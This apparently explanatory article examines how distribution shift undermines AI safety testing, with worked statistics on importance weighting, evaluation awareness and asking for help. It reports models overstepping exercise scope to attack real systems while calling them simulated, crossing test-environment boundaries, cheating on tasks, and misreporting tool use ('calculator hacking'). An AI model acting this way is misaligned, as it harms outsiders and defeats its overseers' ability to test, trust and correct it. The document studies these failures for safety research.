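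Telling the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty made a large difference. With that instruction added, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Its original decision to stop at the real company may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Instructions also became less effective as the runs went on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing in its context, but 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays all start partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may simply continue what came before.

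### The situation missing from the tests

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

These rates don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in deployment. In every harmful run, the model's output also correctly identified at least part of the situation as fake. The replication therefore cannot show how the newer models would treat a real system that they misidentified as simulated.

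Models could complete a related set of coding tasks, unrelated to hacking, only by probing or crossing the boundary of the test environment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic's safety tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Reweighting the existing tests could not have fixed this gap in coverage.

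The Opus 4.6 incident complicates this a little because it happened in January 2026, before the others, so Anthropic's records already contained one accidental example of an impossible task with an open connection. But the company did not identify it until August, and a covariate-shift correction would have had to give that single run an enormous weight.

The exercises also measured the wrong thing for this purpose. They were meant to test the models' capabilities, so they scored whether a model found the hidden information. The score did not penalize harm to outsiders, so reweighting it would only have produced a better estimate of hacking ability.

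### Which kind of failure was it?

No single diagnosis fits all four incidents. An omitted variable best explains the Opus 4.7 case, because the exercise never stated the limits of the model's authority and the model behaved differently once the researchers stated them. Mythos 5 also lacked a fact at first, since its prompt was wrong about the internet, but the evidence soon revealed the error. The remaining failure was in how the model used the information it had. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 both faced tasks that had become impossible, which suggests that they lacked experience with giving up, although Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 case less closely.

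Not all of this can be called goal misgeneralization, with "get the flag" as the proxy for "get the flag within the rules", because that would require the training rewards to have been correct, and some were not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review in April flagged more than 10% of the company's training environments for problems such as hackable rewards and broken tasks. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. Giving such episodes more weight could have reinforced this behaviour if their rewards were also flawed.

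Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with exploitable rewards. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. Faulty rewards can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but it is unknown whether they caused these incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the milder forms of biased reasoning it found in training did not become more common as training went on.

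Some direct evidence suggests that situations missing from training played a part. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these environments, partly because staff found it more usable. Safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, within normal run-to-run variation.

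Anthropic later took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a wider set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the new version 2.8, and the released model 4.1. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the environments out.

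## Can reweighted test results predict behaviour in deployment?

Even if importance weights don't change what a large network learns in training, engineers can apply them to its test results to predict how it will behave in deployment. This works only if the test data cover the kinds of input found in deployment, the rule linking inputs to correct outputs stays the same, and the weights are not too uneven.

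Safety tests often need this correction because developers fill them with hard cases. Suppose attempts to trick the company's assistant make up 80% of a test but only 1% of real requests. The assistant fails on 10% of these attempts and 0.1% of ordinary requests, so its failure rate on the test is about 8%. Weighting the results to match real use gives 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. The weighted figure is less precise because ordinary requests make up only a fifth of the test but each has a weight of 4.95, so a test with 1,000 requests has an effective sample size of about 204.

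*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the same adjustment for benchmarks that average their scores over many subjects. Developers would weight each subject by its share of real use, which they can take from usage logs.

### Weights from features that people choose

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method that relies on people to say what has changed. Users write "slicing functions", yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". Mandoline compares the answers on labelled test data with those on unlabelled deployment data, and computes its weights from the answers alone. It uses a version of KLIEP that allows for slicing functions that are sometimes wrong.

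A few yes-or-no answers are much easier to compare than full texts. They also leave out irrelevant differences, such as new dates, that could push the weights towards zero.

The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the shifts that Chen and Goel's team studied. The classifier-based weights come from a model trained to tell test inputs from deployment inputs.

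| Shift | No weights | Classifier-based weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry photographs of faces rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments mention different identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs come from many genres instead of one | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

One slice ("blurry") was enough for the faces because the researchers had created the shift by changing the share of blurry images. Nobody had such a complete description of the change in genres, and the error there was much larger.

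In another experiment, the deployment data consisted of sentence pairs designed to defeat a common shortcut, and the test data contained only a few of them. With one slice, the reweighted estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the classifier's own estimate as a slice reduced it to 0.6.

The bias from an incomplete set of slices is at most

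Σ p_deploy(g) · Σ |p_deploy(h|g) − p_test(h|g)|

where g stands for the answers to the slicing questions and h for relevant features that they miss. The first sum runs over g and the second over h. Suppose the company weights requests only by whether they are routine or unusual. Odd invoices make up 90% of the unusual requests in its tests and attempts to delete backups the other 10%, but in deployment the split is even. If the assistant mishandles 10% of the invoices and 60% of the deletions, the tests suggest a 15% error rate on unusual requests when the true rate is 35%. With unusual requests at half of deployment, the overall estimate is 10 points too low. The formula allows for up to 40 points.

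Later methods mostly change how engineers choose what to match. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), which concerns predictions across a map, matches the distribution of each of a few task descriptors separately. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) estimated performance more accurately than its competitors in tests with linear models when only a few features shifted. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies weighting to language models that write code. It fits one model to the prompts of an old benchmark and another to those of a new one, then reweights the old results to predict the new score without running any code.

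### What a clean test result can rule out

When developers test for dangerous behaviour, they hope to see no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each of 3,000 independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So if a model passes 3,000 such tests and they represent deployment, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after n tests without a failure is close to 3/n.

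*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to eight public test suites. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it gives a bound of 0.14%. Tests that share a template provide less evidence than independent tests. If each template has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 tests are then equivalent to about 880 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

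Weighting a clean result still gives zero failures, but the weights do affect the bound. Let b be the bound on the failure rate under the test distribution, and choose a threshold M for the weights. Then

R_deploy ≤ M · b + P_deploy( w > M )

The first term covers situations that are at most M times as common in deployment as in testing. The second term is the share of deployment made up of all other situations, where the model might always fail. It includes every situation that never occurs in testing, because the weight of such a situation is infinite.

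Suppose 5% of deployment consists of situations that the tests could never have included, and the 3,000 tests represent the other 95% perfectly. Every test then has a weight of 0.95, and the bound is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower this bound, because they don't reduce the 5% term.

| Share of deployment never tested | Bound after 3,000 clean tests | Bound after 300,000 clean tests |
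|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.101% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.001% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.001% |

The 5.1% figure is a bound rather than a forecast, since the model may handle the untested situations perfectly well. But any bound below 5.1% needs an assumption about how the model generalizes, and the clean results don't supply one. Developers also seldom know what share of deployment use is untested. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a collection were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The collections clearly do not represent ordinary use, although they may still resemble real attacks.

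### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid large weights by drawing their tests from actual use, because every weight is 1 if users keep sending the same mix of messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for the new model was the share of these replies that a grading model marked as misbehaviour.

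In categories where both methods apply, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, compared with 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, though they did better where rates had changed substantially.

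The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

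Rare failures are still easy to miss. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and using weights to correct for the oversampling. That would help with situations that are rare in the old traffic, but not with ones that arise only because the new model has new abilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

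### When the model can recognize a test

A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in the two. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete records of its own work, it labelled as tests 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests and 5.38% of those from production.

This suggests an argument against reweighting such tests. Suppose the model detects whether its input looks like a test or real use. Engineers must either include this feature when they compute the importance weights or leave it out.

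If the weights account for whether an input looks real, they become extreme. Even at the lower recognition rate of 98.9%, only 33 of 3,000 tests look real, compared with almost 95% of deployment inputs. Each of those 33 tests gets a weight of 86 and each of the others gets about 0.05, so the effective sample size is 37. If the model passes all 33, its failure rate on real-looking inputs could still be as high as 8.7%. At a recognition rate of 100%, no test looks real and coverage fails.

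If they leave it out, the estimate may be biased. Let F_real be the model's failure rate on inputs that look real and F_test its failure rate on inputs that look like tests. If the tests match deployment in every other respect, the true failure rate exceeds the estimate by

[ P_deploy(looks real) − P_test(looks real) ] · ( F_real − F_test )

With the same recognition rates, the first factor is about 0.94. If a model fails on 1% of inputs that look like tests and 5% of inputs that look real, its failure rate in deployment would therefore be about 3.7 percentage points higher than the rate estimated from the tests.

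The bias is zero if either factor is zero. If recognizing a test doesn't change what the model does, then looking like a test is an irrelevant feature of the kind Mandoline leaves out, and engineers can safely ignore it. Otherwise, they must either include the feature and get degenerate weights or leave it out and get biased ones.

Better-designed tests may not remove every clue that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. Weights based on current use would also give these tests zero weight, although they are meant to prepare for future use.

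### Does recognition change what models do?

Models are often far from perfect at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify a varied set of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their judgements also partly reflected features that had little to do with testing. For real conversations, the identity of the model that had written them explained about 11% of the variation in judgements. When recognition is this imperfect, models mistake some tests for real conversations, so the weights can be usable.

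The classification task also measures only whether a model can recognize a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and deployment prompts produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it studied. This means the information was available to the models, but it doesn't establish whether they use it.

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people were simulated. If real situations can look like tests to a model, its behaviour in apparent tests is direct evidence about its behaviour in part of deployment. The researchers therefore advise testers to take harmful behaviour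 seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and co-authors that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models unexpectedly did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. Tests can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, and the model's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises the test.

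A correction estimated on one model version could be badly wrong for the next, because newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, presented as tentative, that added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

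cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. According to that report, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. It offers little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Measuring the difference between F_real and F_test requires graded examples of real behaviour, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison.

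### Models built to behave differently

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that behaved differently on two sets of tasks. Both sets contained the same multiple-choice science questions and differed only in a prefix, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

The researchers first trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly on set A and refuses on set B, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to respond as each about half the time, with an accuracy of 0.40 on both sets. They then used reinforcement learning on set A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose to 0.63, close to the model's level before any of this training, and accuracy on B fell to 0. The model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on B instead made it answer as Bob.

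Test results from set A would have been useless for predicting the model's behaviour on set B. Both sets contain the same questions, so weights based on the questions alone all equal 1, and the reweighted results predict an accuracy of 63% on B. Weights based on the full input, including the prefix, are undefined because no input from B occurs in A.

The researchers describe such a model as a mixture of fixed policies:

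π(y|x) = Σ w_i · π_i(y|x)

Here the w_i are the policies' shares of the mixture, not importance weights. In their mathematical model, each share depends on a score, and training changes the score at the rate

w_i · ( r_i − r̄ )

where r_i is the policy's average training reward and r̄ is the average over the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear, whatever they would have done outside training. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger initial share pulls further ahead. In a case like CoinRun, where the intended goal and the proxy earn the same reward, a proxy policy that starts with the larger share would keep gaining on the intended one.

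These models failed because the researchers had trained them to. Barzdukas and colleagues say that the setup is deliberately artificial and may not resemble natural failures, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how likely they are. However, accuracy on the untrained set also fell to zero in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the two sets differed in the kinds of questions they contained rather than in their prefixes.

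A larger version used six prefixes, A to F, and 20 policies. Each policy answered on a different combination of three prefixes and refused on the rest. After training on A, D and F, the model almost exclusively followed the one policy that answered on all three. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on those prefixes and fell to 0 on B, C and E, so the broader training had taught it more precisely where to refuse.

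The last experiment labelled the questions with years. One policy answered questions labelled 2024 and refused later ones, another answered up to 2025, and a third up to 2026. The model mostly followed the 2024 policy at first. Training on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0 throughout. None of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so selecting among them could not raise that accuracy. A developer who retrained the model on the latest tasks each year and tested it on the same tasks would have seen it improve every time, with no warning that it would fail on the following year's tasks.

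## What can address these failures, and what extra information does it need?

Labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs cannot show that the correct labels have changed, or which of two rules that fit the training data equally well is the intended one. A method that handles either problem needs other information, such as labelled deployment examples, a person the system can ask, or training data from several environments. If designers can create the situations missing from training, they can also use minimax-regret training or more varied safety training.

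### Weighting inputs and answers together

With some labelled deployment examples, engineers can weight each training example by how much more common its input and answer are together in deployment than in training. The derivation of this joint weighting is shorter than the one for covariate shift:

R_deploy(f) = Σ p_deploy(x,y) · loss(f(x), y)

R_deploy(f) = Σ p_train(x,y) · [ p_deploy(x,y) / p_train(x,y) ] · loss(f(x), y)

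R_deploy(f) = E_train[ w(x,y) · loss(f(x), y) ]

No step assumes a fixed rule, so the identity holds under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them. It is the best reply to the claim that importance weighting cannot handle concept shift. The weight has two factors:

w(x,y) = [ p_deploy(x) / p_train(x) ] · [ p_deploy(y|x) / p_train(y|x) ]

The first factor is the ordinary importance weight. The second corrects for the changed rule, and engineers need labelled deployment examples to estimate it.

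In the earlier example, unusual requests rose from 10% to 50% of the total, and a new policy raised the share of routine requests needing a check from 5% to 29%. Ordinary weights put the simple assistant's error at 22.5%, but its true error was 34.5%. Joint weights are 3.22 for routine requests that needed a check, 0.42 for routine requests that did not, and 5 for all unusual requests. The assistant is wrong on routine requests that needed a check (4.5% of training requests) and unusual requests that did not (4%), so its weighted error is 4.5% × 3.22 + 4% × 5, or 34.5%.

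The company could have found this figure without weights, by averaging the assistant's errors over the labelled deployment requests. Joint weighting is more useful in training, because a network can learn things from 10,000 old examples that it could not learn from a few hundred new ones.

Coverage now applies to pairs, so every combination of input and answer that can occur in deployment must have a positive probability in training. Weighting therefore cannot correct many concept shifts. Suppose the old policy never required a check on routine requests about customer data, and the new one always does. No old example pairs such a request with "check", so the weight for that pair is infinite. This problem does not show up in the weights above because they are based on a description that only separates routine requests from unusual ones. Those weights increase the influence of old routine requests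 that needed a check for other reasons, and a network that reads the full text would still learn to pass requests about customer data without a check.

### Estimating joint weights while a network trains

Joint weights are hard to estimate for images or text. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe a circular problem: engineers need good weights to train the network, but they need a trained network to extract the features from which to estimate the weights. Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two tasks. For each small batch of data, it does the following:

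1. It computes the network's loss on some training examples and on some labelled deployment examples.
2. It uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the training losses resemble the deployment losses.
3. It updates the network using the weighted training losses.

The main tests used training data with wrong labels, which is a form of concept shift. Once the network has begun to learn the true pattern, a wrong label usually produces a high loss. Correctly labelled deployment examples mostly have low losses, so the method gives the mislabelled examples weights near zero. The table shows test accuracy on two image datasets after the researchers changed 40% of the training labels at random and kept 1,000 correctly labelled examples to stand in for deployment.

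| How the weights were estimated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| From the raw images | 44.3% | 10.6% |
| From a network trained beforehand without weights | 76.4% | 47.4% |
| From the network as it trained | 80.4% | 53.7% |

Weights made much less difference when only the frequency of the answers changed. On clothing photographs with a 100:1 imbalance between classes, accuracy was 84.0% with dynamic weights, 83.5% without weights and 83.3% with the exact weights. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights often have little lasting effect. Weights can have a lasting effect when labels are wrong, because a weight of zero removes an example and the network no longer has to fit it.

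The 2020 method solves a separate optimization problem for every batch, which is slow. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up, usually by taking only one gradient step from the previous weights, since the network is about to change anyway. This cut the time per training pass on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, by more than 95%. With 40% of the labels wrong, the method's best version reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% without weights and 11.6% for a network trained only on the 20,000 correctly labelled examples.

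The faster method can work with very few deployment labels. On CIFAR-10, one version scored 87.1% with 1,000 labels and 86.1% with 10, while the original method fell from 85.4% to 61.0%. But random label errors are an easy case, because a few correct examples are enough to show that losses should be low. If a policy change affected one request in 100, a sample of 10 labelled requests would have about a 10% chance of including an affected request.

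Matching losses could also make misgeneralization worse. Suppose an assistant has learned to check dangerous requests only when they come from outsiders. A correctly labelled dangerous request from an employee then produces a high loss, just as a labelling error would. If the deployment sample contains no such request, the method may give the training example a weight near zero, discarding the evidence against the wrong rule.

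### Deployment examples outside coverage

In 2023, Fang, Lu and colleagues, in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extended joint weighting to cases where coverage fails. Their method splits the labelled deployment examples into those that could have occurred in training and those that could not. If α is the share of deployment inside coverage, then

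R_deploy(f) = α · E_train[ w(x,y) · loss(f(x), y) ] + (1 − α) · E_outside[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Here w compares the covered part of deployment with training, and E_outside is an average over the rest of deployment. In practice, a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data, and deployment examples that fall outside it join the training set directly.

A small experiment compares ordinary joint weighting with the generalized method. Points lie in a two-by-two grid of squares, and training includes only the two squares on the left, where the top one is red and the bottom one blue. Both methods also receive just one labelled deployment point from each of the four squares. Ordinary joint weighting uses these points only to set weights for the training examples, so it extends the pattern on the left to the right. It works well if the right-hand squares have the same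 colours as their neighbours, but does no better than guessing if the colours are reversed. The generalized method performs well in both cases.

The reversed squares resemble misgeneralization because "top means red" fits the training data perfectly. Labelled points from the right-hand squares fix the problem, and the weights contribute nothing there.

Suppose the company has 10,000 training requests and 200 labelled deployment requests, of which 20 are outside coverage. Each of the 20 then counts about 56 times as much as an average training request, but a large network could still memorize them.

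The split also depends only on inputs, so it misses cases where the correct answer to a familiar input has changed. Fang and colleagues consider such changes very rare, but a new policy on customer data would cause one. They also acknowledge that the labelled sample must come from exactly the deployment distribution and cannot be very small.

### Weighting people's preferences

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, apply joint weighting to direct preference optimization (DPO). Each weight covers a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label b that records which one people preferred:

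w(x, y₁, y₂, b) = p_deploy(x, y₁, y₂, b) / p_train(x, y₁, y₂, b)

Engineers therefore don't have to know whether the prompts, the responses or the preferences have changed. They do need a small set of labelled comparisons from deployment. The researchers simulated three shifts:

| Scenario | Training data | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful and harmless responses |
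| Science | Science fiction and science prompts | Science prompts |
| Culture | American and Indian preference labels | Indian preference labels |

Overall, weighting improved the win rate by about 4% over standard DPO. The gains were smaller in the culture scenario, where the preferences themselves differed. Performance fell as the shifts became more severe.

In all three scenarios, the training data was a mixture that already contained comparisons of the kind found in deployment, as the coverage assumption requires, and the method picked these out. If the training data had contained only American labels, weighting would have had few examples to use wherever Indian preferences differed.

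### A few labels where candidate rules disagree

Labels go further when engineers choose which inputs to label. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn, first trains several classifiers that all fit the training data but differ as much as possible on unlabelled deployment inputs. With two classifiers, it minimizes

training loss of f₁ + training loss of f₂ + λ · I( f₁(x′), f₂(x′) )

where x′ is a deployment input, I is the mutual information between the two predictions, and λ sets how strongly the method discourages dependence. Another term stops a classifier from giving the same answer to everything. Engineers then label a few inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and keep the classifier that gets them right.

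Suppose the rules "check dangerous requests" and "check dangerous requests from outsiders" disagree on 1% of deployment requests. An engineer who labels requests at random needs 100 labels on average to find one on which the rules disagree. An engineer who already has both rules can select such a request directly, and one correct label then shows which rule is intended. Even if 10% of labels are wrong, a majority vote over five such requests picks the wrong rule less than 1% of the time.

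Finding both rules is the hard part. They agree on 99% of requests, so their predictions are strongly dependent, and a penalty on mutual information would steer training away from this pair. The method suits cases where the proxy and the intended rule often disagree in deployment. It also needs unlabelled examples on which they disagree, and it fails if none of the classifiers has learned the intended rule.

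Armstrong and colleagues used no labels from the new setting. After the usual training, their CoinRun agent kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward, and learned to pursue the coin. The new levels can reveal that moving right and getting the coin are different goals, but not which one the designers wanted, so the algorithm must favour some candidate goals over others. A preference that picks the intended goal in CoinRun could pick the proxy in another task.

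### An agent that asks for help

The methods so far rely on someone collecting data from deployment. An agent that can ask for help gets the missing information when it needs it, as long as it recognizes the need.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. Under five methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed uncertain about what to do. Two other methods used an anomaly detector, either on the screen image or on the agent's internal representation of it.

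Every method beat playing without help, but asking for help at random times did better than the five uncertainty methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The agent that asked when uncertain rarely did so when it came across the coin. It usually asked only after it had reached the right-hand wall, when it had already made its mistake.

To find out why, the researchers trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The policy given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% of the time when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where a coin was often placed. The agent apparently did not represent the coin internally, so a detector that relied on its internal state could not detect that the coin had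 moved.

In a later version of the experiment, by Czempin and colleagues (2026), the expert took over for the rest of the level when the agent asked for help. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that two simple methods worked best. In one, the agent asked when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold, and in the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

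The fixed chance works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer. With a 1% chance per step, it has a 39% chance of asking within 50 steps and 99% within 500. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the agent did irreparable damage at step 30 by pursuing the wrong goal, it would have only a 26% chance of asking in time.

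*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for studying the same problem in a wider range of settings. The agent never works with the expert in training, so it must decide when to hand over control in an unfamiliar environment.

Language model agents can quit a task even when there is nobody to ask. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues with 12 models and 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Adding instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers did not compare these instructions with a prompt that only urged caution, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might deliberately avoid asking, and sees the approach as part of training rather than a way to catch such an agent afterwards.

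### What asking can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent for which a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff μ_t(x,a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x at step t, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret compares it with the mentor:

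regret = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action)

Most learning theory only requires the average mistake to shrink towards zero, which is too weak when a single mistake can be catastrophic. If an agent takes a 1/√T risk of catastrophe at each of T steps, its average risk approaches zero as T grows. But at T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

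The first result is negative. In general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The positive result requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent's regret and its rate of asking then both approach zero over time. Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

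| μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. A request to list the backups and a request to delete them may differ by one word, so this assumption is useful only if the numerical description of requests places them far apart. The CoinRun agent's description of its screen apparently omitted the coin. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it gives no protection if the mentor would approve the deletion.

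### Rules that hold in every environment

Training data from several environments can sometimes expose a proxy without any deployment labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that invariant prediction might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. This approach looks for features whose relationship to the right answer is the same in every environment. In the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, a model consists of a representation Φ of the input and a classifier v that uses it, and the same classifier must be the best one in every environment e:

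minimize Σ R_e(v ∘ Φ), where v minimizes R_e(v ∘ Φ) for every e

Suppose the company has labelled requests from two offices of equal size. Judging a request by how dangerous it looks is right 75% of the time in both offices. Judging it by whether the sender is an outsider is right 90% of the time in one office and 80% in the other. A model trained on the pooled data that can use only one of these signals will use the sender, because that signal is right 85% of the time overall. An invariant method excludes the sender signal because its reliability varies between offices. This lowers training accuracy by 10 points, but if the sender signal is right only 10% of the time in deployment, the invariant model is still right 75% of the time.

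The method needs environments in which the proxy's reliability varies. If all the dangerous requests in both offices came from outsiders, "check dangerous requests" and "check dangerous requests from outsiders" would be equally invariant. Likewise, no grouping of the original CoinRun levels into environments could separate getting the coin from moving right. A proxy might also be equally reliable in both offices but fail in a third. More environments reduce this risk, but each needs its own labelled data. If a new policy changes what counts as dangerous, a rule that held in every old environment can be wrong.

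The exact condition is hard to enforce, so engineers usually replace it with a penalty that measures how much a small change to the classifier would reduce the loss in each environment. But a large network can fit every training example. It then has almost no loss left to reduce in any environment, so the penalty is close to zero even if the network relies on the proxy and has memorized the exceptions.
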